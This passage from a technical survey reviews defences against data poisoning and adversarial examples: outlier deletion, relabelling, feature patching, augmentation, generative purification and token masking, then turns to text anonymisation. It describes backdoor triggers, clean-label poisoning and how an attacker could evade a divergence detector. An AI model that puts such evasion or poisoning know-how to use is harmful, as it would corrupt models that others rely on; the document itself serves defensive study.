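The 33.8% detection rate after five iterations is poor, but the classifier still labelled nearly all the missed digits correctly. After 15 iterations, the detector missed very few digits, but the classifier almost always mislabelled them. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the detector caught between 95.56% and 100% of the altered digits, depending on the attack's target confidence for the wrong label.

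Results on SVHN were weaker. With the cut-off set to accept 94% of normal images, the detector caught 94.67% of the least confident attacks when the sanitised model used a deletion threshold of 0.9, but only 83.22% at 0.999. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the smaller training set. On MNIST, the combined system handled 94.8% of normal digits correctly, 4.5 points lower than the original network alone. The detection range in the abstract, "between 94.67% to 99.89%", combines the detector's rate on SVHN with the whole system's score on MNIST after five iterations. In that MNIST test, the detector itself caught a third of the attacks.

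### What rare examples contribute

Liu and colleagues concluded that outliers help a model generalise but make it less robust. Later evidence for the benefit is strong. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how far a network has to memorise each training example. For a training algorithm $A$ and a data set $S$, the memorisation value of example $i$ is

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

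An example's memorization score is the chance that a trained network classifies it correctly when it was in the training set, minus the chance when it wasn't. A typical photo of a bee scores near 0, because a network can learn to classify it from the other bee photos. A photo of a bee from an odd angle may score near 1. Retraining without each example would take millions of runs, so researchers trained up to 4,000 networks on random 70% subsets of the data and, for each example, compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't.

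On ImageNet, about 32% of the examples had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Deleting them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for deleting the same number at random. Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which one memorised training image strongly affected accuracy on a test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Deleting the training images in those pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered accuracy on the affected test images from 72.14% to 45.38%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and nearly all of that loss came from the affected images. The strongest pairs were often near-duplicates, an unintended result of how people had collected the images. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those pairs were similar images rather than near-duplicates.

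MNIST had only 35 such pairs, affecting 33 of its 10,000 test images. This probably explains why Liu and colleagues could delete half of MNIST with so little loss of accuracy, and it makes MNIST a poor guide to how deletion affects accuracy on other datasets.

Rare examples may also help a model classify inputs that don't closely resemble any of them. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) prove in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorising rare features separately can help a linear model classify a combination of them that never occurred in training. In experiments on simple data, neural networks' ability to do this depended on their architecture.

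### Fewer outliers or fewer examples?

The claim that outliers hurt robustness is harder to assess, partly because Liu and colleagues reported no control that removed the same number of examples at random. A network trained on half of MNIST differs from the original in both the kind and the number of digits it learned from.

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, included that control. They scored each image by the average length of the loss gradient with respect to its pixels over the $N$ passes of training, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \lVert \nabla_x\, \ell(\theta_t; x, y) \rVert_2$, and kept the images with the lowest scores. A long gradient means that small changes to the image can greatly change the loss, which is what an attacker looks for. These are their results for CIFAR-100 with ordinary training:

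| Share of images kept | Random choice: unaltered, attacked | Easiest images: unaltered, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55.1%, 29.3% | 53.1%, 34.4% |
| 40% | 69.0%, 25.8% | 65.8%, 33.3% |
| 60% | 73.8%, 24.5% | 72.0%, 31.9% |

When the training images are chosen at random, accuracy under attack rises as the training set shrinks, so some of the improvement in 2018 may have come from training on fewer images. The choice of images also mattered, since training on the easiest ones gave accuracy under attack 5 to 7 points higher than training on a random selection at all three sizes. But on CIFAR-10, keeping the easiest 20% gave worse results than keeping a random 20%, with or without an attack.

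The attack in these tests was very weak, changing each pixel by at most 0.8 of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255, a tenth of the usual limit of 8. For attacks at the usual limit, Ramesh and colleagues combined deletion with adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Training on the easiest 60% of CIFAR-10 then gave 48.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 46.3% for a random 60%. The difference on CIFAR-100 was about three points. Their tables don't include the full data sets, so the results can't show whether deleting hard images is better than keeping everything.

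Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, did make that comparison. They deleted the 10,000 hardest of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and adversarially trained a model on the rest. Accuracy under attack rose from 51.80% to 53.36%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Deleting the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered accuracy under attack to 49.71%. These results support the trade-off that Liu and colleagues proposed, but the gain of about 1.6 percentage points is much smaller than the rise from 53.3% to 92.6% on MNIST.

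The gain also shrank when Lee and colleagues allowed smaller alterations, which they explain using the logistic loss. With this loss, an example at distance $m$ on the correct side of the decision boundary influences the model's weights roughly in proportion to $1 - \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. Suppose an attack reduces $m$ by 1. For an easy example with $m = 5$, the influence rises from 0.007 to 0.018. For a hard one with $m = 0.5$, it rises from 0.38 to 0.62. Adversarial training therefore makes hard examples much harder while leaving easy ones nearly as easy as before, and the network ends up memorising the hard ones. Under attack, the network could reach 100% accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in the training set, but reached 0% when they were not.

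Deleting more than about 20% of the images stopped helping, and the best amount to delete depended on the size of the attack. Lee and colleagues saw no practical way to find the right threshold, so they kept the hard images and softened their labels instead.

*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) divided CIFAR-100 into typical and atypical images by memorisation value. After adversarial training on typical images only, a network classified 52% of typical test images correctly under attack. Adding all the atypical images reduced this to 44%, and accuracy on unaltered typical images fell from 92% to 85%. The harm seemed to come from images that resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple. With ordinary training, atypical images did not hurt performance on typical ones. The best evidence that outliers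 in clean data do harm therefore comes from adversarial training, whereas Liu and colleagues' 2018 experiments used ordinary training.

### Wrong labels and rare images

Some outliers are simply mislabelled, and here the case for deletion is better. A network that has fitted a 7 labelled "1" must answer "1" at that point, so an attacker can alter a genuine 7 by moving it towards the mislabelled one. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose the data lie in $k$ equally likely clusters of radius $\rho$, each containing a single class, and each label is wrong with probability $\eta$. If the number of training examples is at least

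$$\frac{k}{\eta}\,\ln\frac{k}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every cluster contains a mislabelled example. Every input is then within $2\rho$ of one, and an attacker who can move inputs that far can fool any classifier that fits the training data perfectly. With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and $\delta = 0.05$, about 76,000 examples are enough.

Sanyal and colleagues found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, and ordinary training fitted all of them. Self sanitisation may therefore miss mislabelled images, just as the loss rule misses poison that the model has fitted, but a network trained on fonts doesn't have this problem.

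They add that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, since ordinary training also draws boundaries that are too simple. Studies differ on how much harm wrong labels do. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that fitting noise can make a model extremely vulnerable even if the true pattern in the data is robust. But the experiments in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) suggest that natural labelling mistakes do less damage than random ones. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* (Chen, Cao and Gu, 2021) proves that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy data and remain nearly optimal if the alterations are moderate.

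A defender would ideally delete the mislabelled images and keep the rare ones, but Feldman and Zhang argue that the two can be statistically indistinguishable when the training set contains only one example of a rare type. Sanyal and colleagues found a similar problem in adversarial training, where the model fails to fit some mislabelled images but also some rare, correctly labelled ones, and then misclassifies test images that resemble the rare ones.

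### Who gets deleted

Rare examples often belong to particular groups of people or things, so deleting them affects some groups more than others. Even on MNIST, Liu and colleagues found that stricter thresholds raised the share of 0s and 6s in the remaining data and lowered the share of 1s and 9s. The share of 8s fell under canonical sanitisation but rose under self sanitisation, perhaps because handwritten 8s differ more from their printed form than other digits do.

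Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measured the effect on ten data sets. In one of them, Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A model can do well on average by looking at the background, but it will fail on a duck in a field. They kept 40% of the data and measured accuracy on whichever group the model handled worst. One of their scores measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the label, so keeping the lowest-scoring examples is much like self sanitisation. On Waterbirds, this gave 30.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 58.2% for a random 40%. It did worse than random selection on every data set except CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where it gave 79.0% and random selection gave 58.9%.

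Average accuracy can hide much of this damage. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, found that a pruning method with one of the best average results on CIFAR-100 had removed entire classes by the time it cut the data to 10% of its original size. *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) describes a similar failure in text, where deleting more than 25% of the posts, hardest first, removed most of the sexist posts that the detector was supposed to learn from.

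A defender can set a separate quota for each class. Vysogorets and colleagues show why this helps with an example in which each input is one number. One class has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With equal numbers of both, the cut-off with the fewest total errors misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out one. Keeping twice as many examples of the spread-out class as of the compact one moves the best cut-off so that both error rates are 9.1%. They delete examples at random within each class, so they don't single out any particular kind. Class quotas wouldn't protect a small group within a class, such as the ducks in fields, unless somebody had labelled the group.

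Outlier detectors don't always single out minorities. *FairOD* (2020) argues that they tend to, because they look for rare cases and a minority is small by definition. But *Picket* (2020) tested a filter for tabular data on two demographic data sets and found a difference of less than 0.05 between majority and minority groups for most sensitive attributes. The risk depends on the outlier score and the data, and a defender can check it by counting deletions per group if the groups are known.

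### Detectors since 2018

Liu and colleagues tested their detector on an attacker who could inspect both models but didn't know that anyone was comparing them. They left attackers who know about the comparison for future work. This gap is serious because a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner, which Liu and colleagues cite, had already shown how such detectors fail. According to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), all ten detection methods in that paper failed once the attack targeted the statistic that the detector measured.

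The statistic here is the divergence between two models. An attacker who knows this needs an image that leads both models to the same wrong answer with similar confidence, like the last one in the table of invented cases. With full access to both models, the attacker could add the divergence to the quantity that the attack minimises. This would probably work, since the two networks have the same architecture and were trained on overlapping data.

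Other defences have mostly fared badly too. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers propose defences and others break them. In one review, researchers circumvented seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference, and in a later one, they broke all thirteen of the defences examined, which dated from 2018 to 2020. Adversarial training has held up better, but it scales poorly to large models, doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack and lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input, has a mathematical guarantee, but usually only for alterations too small for a person to notice.

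## Repairing examples instead of discarding them

Deletion defences also discard clean examples, especially rare ones. Lee and colleagues avoided that loss by keeping hard images and softening their labels. Researchers who study poisoning have also tried correcting labels, changing suspicious values, blending images together, redrawing images with a generative model, and hiding single words. Each repair depends on an assumption about which part of the example is harmful.

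### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, studied an attacker who can flip labels but can't change inputs. Their simulated attacker tries flipping each label in turn, retrains the classifier every time, keeps the flip that most increases the loss on a separate set, and then searches for the next one. They expect such an attacker to choose examples far from the decision boundary, where wrong labels have the most impact. In a spam filter, these would be blatant spam emails labelled "ham". Most similar emails would still have the label "spam", and the defence relies on this:

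1. For each training example, find the $k$ nearest other examples.
2. Find the most common label among them, and the share of the $k$ that carry it.
3. If that share is at least a threshold $\eta$, between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. If necessary, repeat until no label changes.

With $k = 10$ and $\eta = 0.8$, a "ham" email with nine spam neighbours is relabelled "spam", while one with six spam neighbours keeps its label. The main experiments used $\eta = 0.5$. With two classes, the most common label always reaches that threshold, so every example takes its neighbours' majority label, whatever its own label was.

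Paudice and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 examples from each of three data sets: breast cancer records, handwritten ones and sevens, and spam. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the test error by 2.8 for the cancer records, 6.0 for the digits and 4.5 for the spam. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level for the cancer records and the spam, and left it very slightly higher for the digits. With no flipped labels, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it changed some correct labels.

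The defender needs trusted data to choose $k$, and the experiments used another 100 examples that the attacker couldn't change. A large $k$ worked better against many flips and a small one against few or none, but a defender doesn't usually know how many flips there are.

The method also relies on wrong labels being scattered. Paudice and colleagues leave coordinated label flips to future work. In the earlier supplier example, the neighbours' vote would probably relabel the eight genuine invoices as spam, whereas deleting them would at least not add wrong labels.

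### The cost of a mistake

Suppose a spam filter has 1,000 training emails and an attacker has flipped the labels of 50. A detector flags 70 emails, of which 40 have flipped labels and 30 have correct labels. Deleting all 70 leaves only the 10 wrong labels that the detector missed. Relabelling all 70 corrects the 40 flipped labels but makes the 30 correct ones wrong.

| Treatment | Emails left | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
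|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% |
| Relabel what the detector flags | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| Delete what the detector flags | 930 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Relabel, with a perfect detector | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Delete, with a perfect detector | 950 | 0 | 0% |

With a perfect detector, relabelling wins because it keeps all the data. In general, if $p$ of $N$ labels are wrong and the detector catches $c$ of them and raises $f$ false alarms, the share of wrong labels afterwards is

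$$\text{relabelling: } \frac{p - c + f}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{deletion: } \frac{p - c}{N - c - f}$$

Relabelling therefore helps only if $c > f$, meaning that more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Deletion lowers the share of wrong labels as long as flagged emails are mislabelled more often than the overall rate, here 5%, so a detector that is much too unreliable for relabelling can still be useful for deletion.

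Even with a good detector, relabelling has only a small advantage over deletion. If the detector catches 40 flipped labels with no false alarms, relabelling leaves 1.00% of the labels wrong, compared with 1.04% for deletion. A single false alarm raises the figure for relabelling to 1.10%, making it worse than deletion.

With more than two classes, the defender must also pick the right new label. If the detector flags the same 70 examples but the new label is right for only 30 of the 40 mislabelled ones, 50 labels are wrong after the repair, as many as before it.

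These percentages don't measure how useful the deleted emails would have been for training the filter. If the 30 correctly labelled emails include the only ones from a Finnish customer, deleting them may do more harm than the table suggests. If someone has time to read the 70 flagged emails, the best choice is to correct the 40 wrong labels and leave the other 30 alone. This keeps all 1,000 emails in the training set, 10 of them with wrong labels.

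### Clipping, normalising and overwriting values

Some repairs change the input instead of the label. Clipping, a relative of winsorising, limits each number to a fixed range, while normalising rescales the whole list of numbers, for example to length 1:

$$x_j \;\to\; \min(\max(x_j, a_j),\, b_j) \qquad\qquad x \;\to\; \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert_2}$$

Both assume that examples do damage because their inputs are large. This is reasonable for the linear spam filter, because an example with a positive hinge loss changes the weights in proportion to its input $x$, so an email with word counts ten times as large changes them ten times as much. After normalising, every email with a positive hinge loss changes the weights by the same amount.

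Normalising can damage genuine examples, though. In the filter that counts only "pills" and "the", the average spam email has counts of 3 and 10, and the average ham email has counts of 0 and 10. A long spam email with counts of 3 and 40 becomes (0.07, 1.00) when normalised. The ham average becomes (0, 1) and the spam average (0.29, 0.96), so the long email is now closer to the ham average. Clipping the count of "the" at 15 would have kept it recognisable as spam. Neither method helps against poison whose values are all of ordinary size, which includes most clean-label attacks on images.

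Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, tested a more drastic change and compared it directly with deletion. They worked on classifiers that sort network traffic or program files into benign and malicious. The attacker plants a trigger, a pattern of chosen values, in harmless examples whose label "benign" is correct. The classifier learns to take the trigger as a sign of harmlessness, and later lets through malware that contains it. The defence looks for suspect examples in five steps:

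1. Use a decision tree to find the features that matter most for the classification, 4 of about 1,100 for traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for program files. Effective triggers use features like these.
2. Group the benign examples into clusters by those features. Poisoned examples share the trigger's values, so they should end up together.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it and all the malicious examples.
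4. Add the clusters that the model fits best, 5% of them at a time, and retrain after each addition.
5. Stop when 80% of the clusters are in, and treat the rest as suspect.

The defender then either deletes the suspect examples or "patches" them. Patching replaces their most important features with values drawn at random from the examples accepted as clean, and leaves the rest unchanged. The table shows what share of malicious test examples containing the trigger got past the classifier.

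| Data | Share of poison | No defence | Deletion | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 0.1% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| Network traffic | 0.5% | 86% | 6% | 11% |
| Network traffic | 1% | 88% | 0% | 10% |
| Network traffic | 2% | 86% | 0% | 9% |
| Network traffic | 5% | 80% | 0% | 11% |
| Program files | 0.5% | 25% | 6% | 26% |
| Program files | 1% | 34% | 7% | 25% |
| Program files | 2% | 59% | 21% | 68% |

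Deletion stopped the attack at least as well in every row. Patching is meant to keep information from clean examples in suspect clusters, but this benefit was small. On network traffic, the average F1 score for detecting malicious traffic was 93.0% with patching and 92.0% with deletion, though deletion scored higher at three of the five poison levels. Patching did reduce false alarms on program files, from about 2.1% of benign files to 1.6%. Security companies care a great deal about false alarms because each one interferes with a customer's work.

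Patching can also make an attack more successful. Severi and colleagues tested patching and deletion against a stealthier attack on program files, choosing suspect clusters by how the model's loss changed during the procedure. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 4%, 9% and 19% of the time at three levels of poison. Patching raised these figures to 20%, 36% and 36%, while deletion lowered all three below 2%. One possible reason is that the trigger extended beyond the overwritten features. The patched files would then still carry part of the trigger and the label "benign", with random values in the features that the model would otherwise have relied on.

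### Mixing and cutting images

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the examples, such as mirrored photographs. Engineers mostly use it to improve accuracy. It lies between modification and robust training, because the training program makes a new altered copy of each image every time it uses that image and doesn't change the stored data.

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested stronger kinds of augmentation against poison. One of them, mixup, averages two images and their labels:

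$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$, an image of a truck and an image of a deer are blended into a double exposure with the label "70% truck, 30% deer". Blending should protect against targeted attacks, which bend the network's decision boundary around one chosen image and leave a small pocket with the wrong label. Such a pocket should be harder to maintain when the network's output has to change gradually between any two examples.

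CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and splits the label in proportion to area. If a piece of a deer image covers a quarter of a truck image, the label becomes "75% truck, 25% deer". The rectangle may cover a trigger or cut it in two. Cutout blacks out a rectangle instead and keeps the original label. MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss.

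For the backdoor test, Borgnia and colleagues put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on CIFAR-10 images. When every training image in one class had the patch, the backdoor worked 100% of the time and accuracy on clean images was only 85%, presumably because the network recognised that class almost only by the patch. Mixup changed neither figure, since averaging leaves the patch faintly visible with the same label. CutMix reduced the attack's success rate to 36% and raised accuracy to 94%. When a tenth of the class was patched, the attack's success rate was 57% without a defence, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix.

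The order changed for a targeted clean-label attack called gradient matching, which slightly alters 1% of the training images to push the network towards misclassifying one chosen test image. Borgnia and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, in which the attacker prepares the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation.

| Training | Basic attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Accuracy on clean images |
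|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flips and crops | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Each success rate comes from about 20 runs, so differences of five or ten points mean little. The paper's title promises protection without a loss of accuracy, which is roughly true of ordinary mixup and CutMix, but the adaptive attack still succeeded more than half the time against each. The two methods that nearly stopped the basic attack lowered accuracy by 4.6 and 6 percentage points. Accuracy fell further, to 81.6%, with a robust training method that added enough random noise to the training gradients to cut the basic attack's success rate to 1%.

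### Redrawing images with a generative model

A generative model learns what ordinary images look like, so a defender can use it to redraw a suspicious image in a more ordinary form. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced one version of this for adversarial examples. The method adds enough random noise to drown out the attacker's changes, then restores the picture with a diffusion model, which has learned to remove noise. The amount of noise has to be limited because too much destroys the picture along with the attack.

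Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, moved the idea to training data. They purify all the training images once and then train an ordinary classifier on the results. Besides a diffusion version, they built one around an energy function $G$, a network that gives natural-looking images low values. Each step moves the image a little towards lower energy and adds some noise $\varepsilon_t$, with a step size $s$:

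$$x_{t+1} = x_t - s\,\nabla_x G(x_t) + \sqrt{2s}\;\varepsilon_t$$

After about 150 steps, a poisoned image was closer to its clean original than to its poisoned version. The diffusion model reached the same point in about 75 steps.

Purification assumes that poison consists of small changes that the generative model rates as unnatural. The defender doesn't have to know which images are poisoned and can train the model on images other than the ones it will purify. Training on poisoned images also works in most cases, although a strong attack succeeded 18% of the time on average when the energy-based version was trained on strongly poisoned images.

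*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the many small steps with a single pass. Its network encodes a CIFAR-10 picture as an 8 by 8 grid of vectors, swaps each vector for the nearest entry in a learned codebook of 512, and rebuilds the picture from those entries. The encoded picture takes up 576 bits, compared with 24,576 for the original pixels, which leaves little room for a faint pattern. Even a codebook of 64 entries brought the attacks' success close to zero, and a larger one mainly preserved more detail. The method is more than fifty times faster than purifiers that take hundreds of steps.

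Both papers compare purification with EPIC, the deletion method of Yang and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor.

| Defence | Operation | Gradient matching: success, accuracy | Narcissus: success, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44%, 94.8% | 44.0%, 94.9% |
| EPIC | Deletes images | 10%, 85.1% | 27.3%, 82.2% |
| JPEG compression | Modifies images | 0%, 90.0% | 1.8%, 92.9% |
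| PureGen, energy version | Modifies images | 1%, 93.0% | 1.4%, 92.9% |
| PureGen, diffusion version | Modifies images | 0%, 90.9% | 1.6%, 91.0% |
| PureVQ-GAN | Modifies images | 0%, 92.8% | 1.6%, 94.6% |

All four modifications beat deletion on both measures, the opposite of the malware result. However, EPIC is only one deletion method, and it did better in Han and colleagues' tests of a different attack. The kind of poison probably explains more of the difference. Here it is a faint pattern over a genuine, correctly labelled picture, so erasing the pattern recovers a good training example. In the malware study, patching overwrote informative features with random values and was not guaranteed to remove the trigger.

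JPEG compression, which only discards fine detail, did surprisingly well given how little computation it needs. It was less reliable on CINIC-10, a larger collection of similar images, where Narcissus still succeeded 19% of the time on average and 92% of the time for the worst class. With PureGen's diffusion version, those rates were 5% and 8%. Purifying CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy version and 4,181 seconds with the diffusion version, compared with 3,690 seconds to train the classifier, but a defender has to purify each data set only once.

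Modification has a clear advantage when an attacker has poisoned too much data to delete. Bhat and colleagues tested Narcissus with 10% poison, which in CIFAR-10 amounts to every image of one class. A perfect deletion defence would leave the classifier no images of that class to learn from. The diffusion version cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 6%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 84.6% to 85.9%. The energy version cut the success rate only to 52%. When the attacker could also change each pixel twice as much, neither version helped much, and the attack still succeeded 54% of the time even when the defence alternated between them.

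An outlier score can be used to choose which examples to repair, without deleting any. In another variant, Bhat and colleagues ranked the images by energy and purified only those with the highest values. Against the stronger changes with 1% poison, this left an attack success of 5.7% and an accuracy of 90.5%, while purifying every image with the diffusion model gave 5.2% and 86.2%. A clean image flagged by mistake loses some detail but stays in the training set.

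Purification repairs the input but not the label. If an attacker has put a sticker on a stop sign and labelled it "speed limit", removing the sticker leaves an ordinary stop sign with the wrong label. *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2024) therefore also works out the true labels of the purified images with a separately trained model, and reports success against nine attacks. *ECLIPSE* (2024) addresses another weakness, that some kinds of poison survive noise better than others. It trains a diffusion model on a very small set of clean images and adds a light corruption step to remove the remaining poison.

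Triggers that look natural are harder to remove. Khaddaj and colleagues' cats in hats are plausible photographs, so nothing in particular would make a generative model remove the hat. The attacks on PureVQ-GAN in the table also predate the defence, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who designs poison to survive the codebook.

### Masking single tokens

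The text equivalent of erasing a pattern is to hide the unwanted words and keep the rest of the document. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, this left the largest model with far less medical knowledge than removing whole documents from the same collection of educational web pages did.

Medical tokens had to be labelled before they could be masked. The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. Of these features, 600 were selected as related to medicine, and a token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. The label then spread to adjacent tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder on the whole collection would have cost too much, so a small classifier was trained to imitate its labels. The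 classifier reads the text in both directions, because only the context shows whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

Masking does better than removing whole documents because it can remove a medical sentence from a page about farming and keep the rest of the page. Its advantage didn't come from a better detector. On web pages, the token classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 and the document classifier 0.94, each measured against its own reference labels. Rathi and Radford also varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained models with 521 million parameters on the results. Among models that were equally poor at medicine, those trained with masking were better at biology.

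The difference also showed up in later training. An attacker with a copy of a model can try to restore its missing knowledge by training it on medical text. At the largest size, this took roughly nine times as much text after token replacement as after document removal. Rathi and Radford also trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with replaced tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary questions notably more often. The model trained after document removal refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

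Wrongly masking a token does less harm than wrongly relabelling an example, because it removes only one word from what the model learns and adds nothing false. Failing to mask a token that should be masked is more harmful. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, even a small increase in errors made masking much less effective. A defender can compensate by masking more aggressively, but this also makes the model worse at everything else. It works best for large models, which can learn the permitted subjects from less text.

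Masking also depends on a classifier being able to recognise the words that carry the unwanted knowledge. It mostly can in medical text, where nobody is trying to hide that knowledge, although Rathi and Radford warn that some influential tokens may still get through. An attacker can choose text in which the classifier has nothing recognisable to find. Rewriting every document isn't dependable either, since *Phantom Transfer* found that neither filtering nor paraphrasing reliably removed one kind of poison.

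## Protecting the people in the data

A hospital that masks a patient's name is using the same operation as Rathi and Radford, who masked medical words, but it does so to protect the patient. The hospital's records are accurate and have not been tampered with, so an outsider who reads them, or queries a model trained on them, may learn something true about a patient.

### Redaction, generalisation and rewriting

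Some details, such as a full name or a passport number, point directly to one person. Pilán and colleagues distinguish them from quasi-identifiers, such as sex, birth date and postcode, which identify somebody only in combination. Suppose a hospital wants to share this invented note, which contains both kinds:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Maria Holm, 47, a beekeeper from Norby, broke her wrist on 12 March. She has had epilepsy since a car crash at 19. |
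| Redacted | █████, ██, a beekeeper from █████, broke her wrist on █████. She has had epilepsy since a car crash at ██. |
| Generalised | A woman in her forties, a farmer from the south, broke a bone in spring. She has had a neurological condition since an accident in her youth. |
| Rewritten | The patient needed treatment for a fracture after a fall. She has a long-standing neurological condition. |

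Redaction software usually looks for names, places and dates, so it can miss an identifying word like "beekeeper". Gusain and Leith (2025), in *Improving Privacy Benefits of Redaction*, warn that hiding chosen words is rarely enough, because the surrounding text can still reveal the secret. They trained a network to pick the words whose removal makes sensitive sentences hardest to tell from harmless ones. Their method needed to mask only 20–30% of the words for reasonable privacy, compared with almost 80% for an earlier method. Both figures rest on an estimate of how similar the two sets of sentences are, so neither level of masking is guaranteed to protect privacy.

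A generalised detail is still true, but it is hard to choose how broad to make it. Pilán and colleagues have a language model propose replacements at several levels, such as "farmer", "outdoor worker" and "worker" for "beekeeper". The model then guesses the original word from each replacement and the rest of the note, and the system keeps the most informative replacement that doesn't lead to a correct guess. On a benchmark for anonymising text, this raised the risk of re-identification by less than one percentage point compared with removing the words.

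Rewriting produces new text, so it can drop a revealing detail that no list of identifiers includes, but it can also introduce errors. The rewritten note above mentions an invented fall. For a medical researcher, an error like that may be worse than a missing detail.

### Six records and k-anonymity

The danger of quasi-identifiers in tables has been clear for decades. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, matched public voter rolls with hospital records that contained no names or addresses, and found the medical history of the governor of Massachusetts (Geist, 2026). Three years later she showed that ZIP code, date of birth and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population.

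The rule known as k-anonymity addresses this kind of matching. Every combination of quasi-identifiers in the released table must occur in at least $k$ records, so that an outsider who knows somebody's age, sex and postcode can't narrow the search to fewer than $k$ rows. Take six patients and $k = 2$:

| Patient | Age, sex, postcode | Diagnosis | Released as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34, F, 4021 | Asthma | 30–39, F, 402* |
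| 2 | 37, F, 4025 | Diabetes | 30–39, F, 402* |
| 3 | 52, M, 4102 | Depression | 50–59, M, 410* |
| 4 | 55, M, 4106 | Depression | 50–59, M, 410* |
| 5 | 58, M, 4109 | Depression | 50–59, M, 410* |
| 6 | 91, F, 4188 | Arthritis | Whole record suppressed |

The hospital has modified five records and deleted one. Deletion alone would have emptied the table, since all six patients start out unique. Generalisation alone would have put patient 6 in a group with the two younger women, with an age range such as 30–99 and a postcode of 4***, making their ages nearly useless. Deleting the outlier protects her and keeps the other records precise, but it also distorts the data by lowering the average age from 54.5 to 47.2.

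A table can satisfy k-anonymity and still reveal a diagnosis. A neighbour who knows that a certain 55-year-old man is in the released table can't tell which of three rows is his, but all three list "depression", so the neighbour learns his diagnosis anyway.

The rule is hard to apply to free text. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) explain in *A False Sense of Privacy* that the same fact can be worded in many ways, which makes it difficult to list quasi-identifiers consistently and count how many notes share them.

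### What a sanitised note still gives away

Xin and colleagues measured the leak by attacking sanitised text. One of their data sets was MedQA, a collection of questions from the US medical licensing exam, each with a paragraph about a patient. The attack works as follows:

1. A language model breaks each original record into single facts.
2. The attacker gets three of these facts, chosen at random and reworded, as if from a friend or a social media post.
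3. A search program finds the closest match for each fact in the sanitised data, and the record with the most matches wins.
4. A language model compares that record with the original and scores how much of each original fact it supports, with partial credit for similar information.

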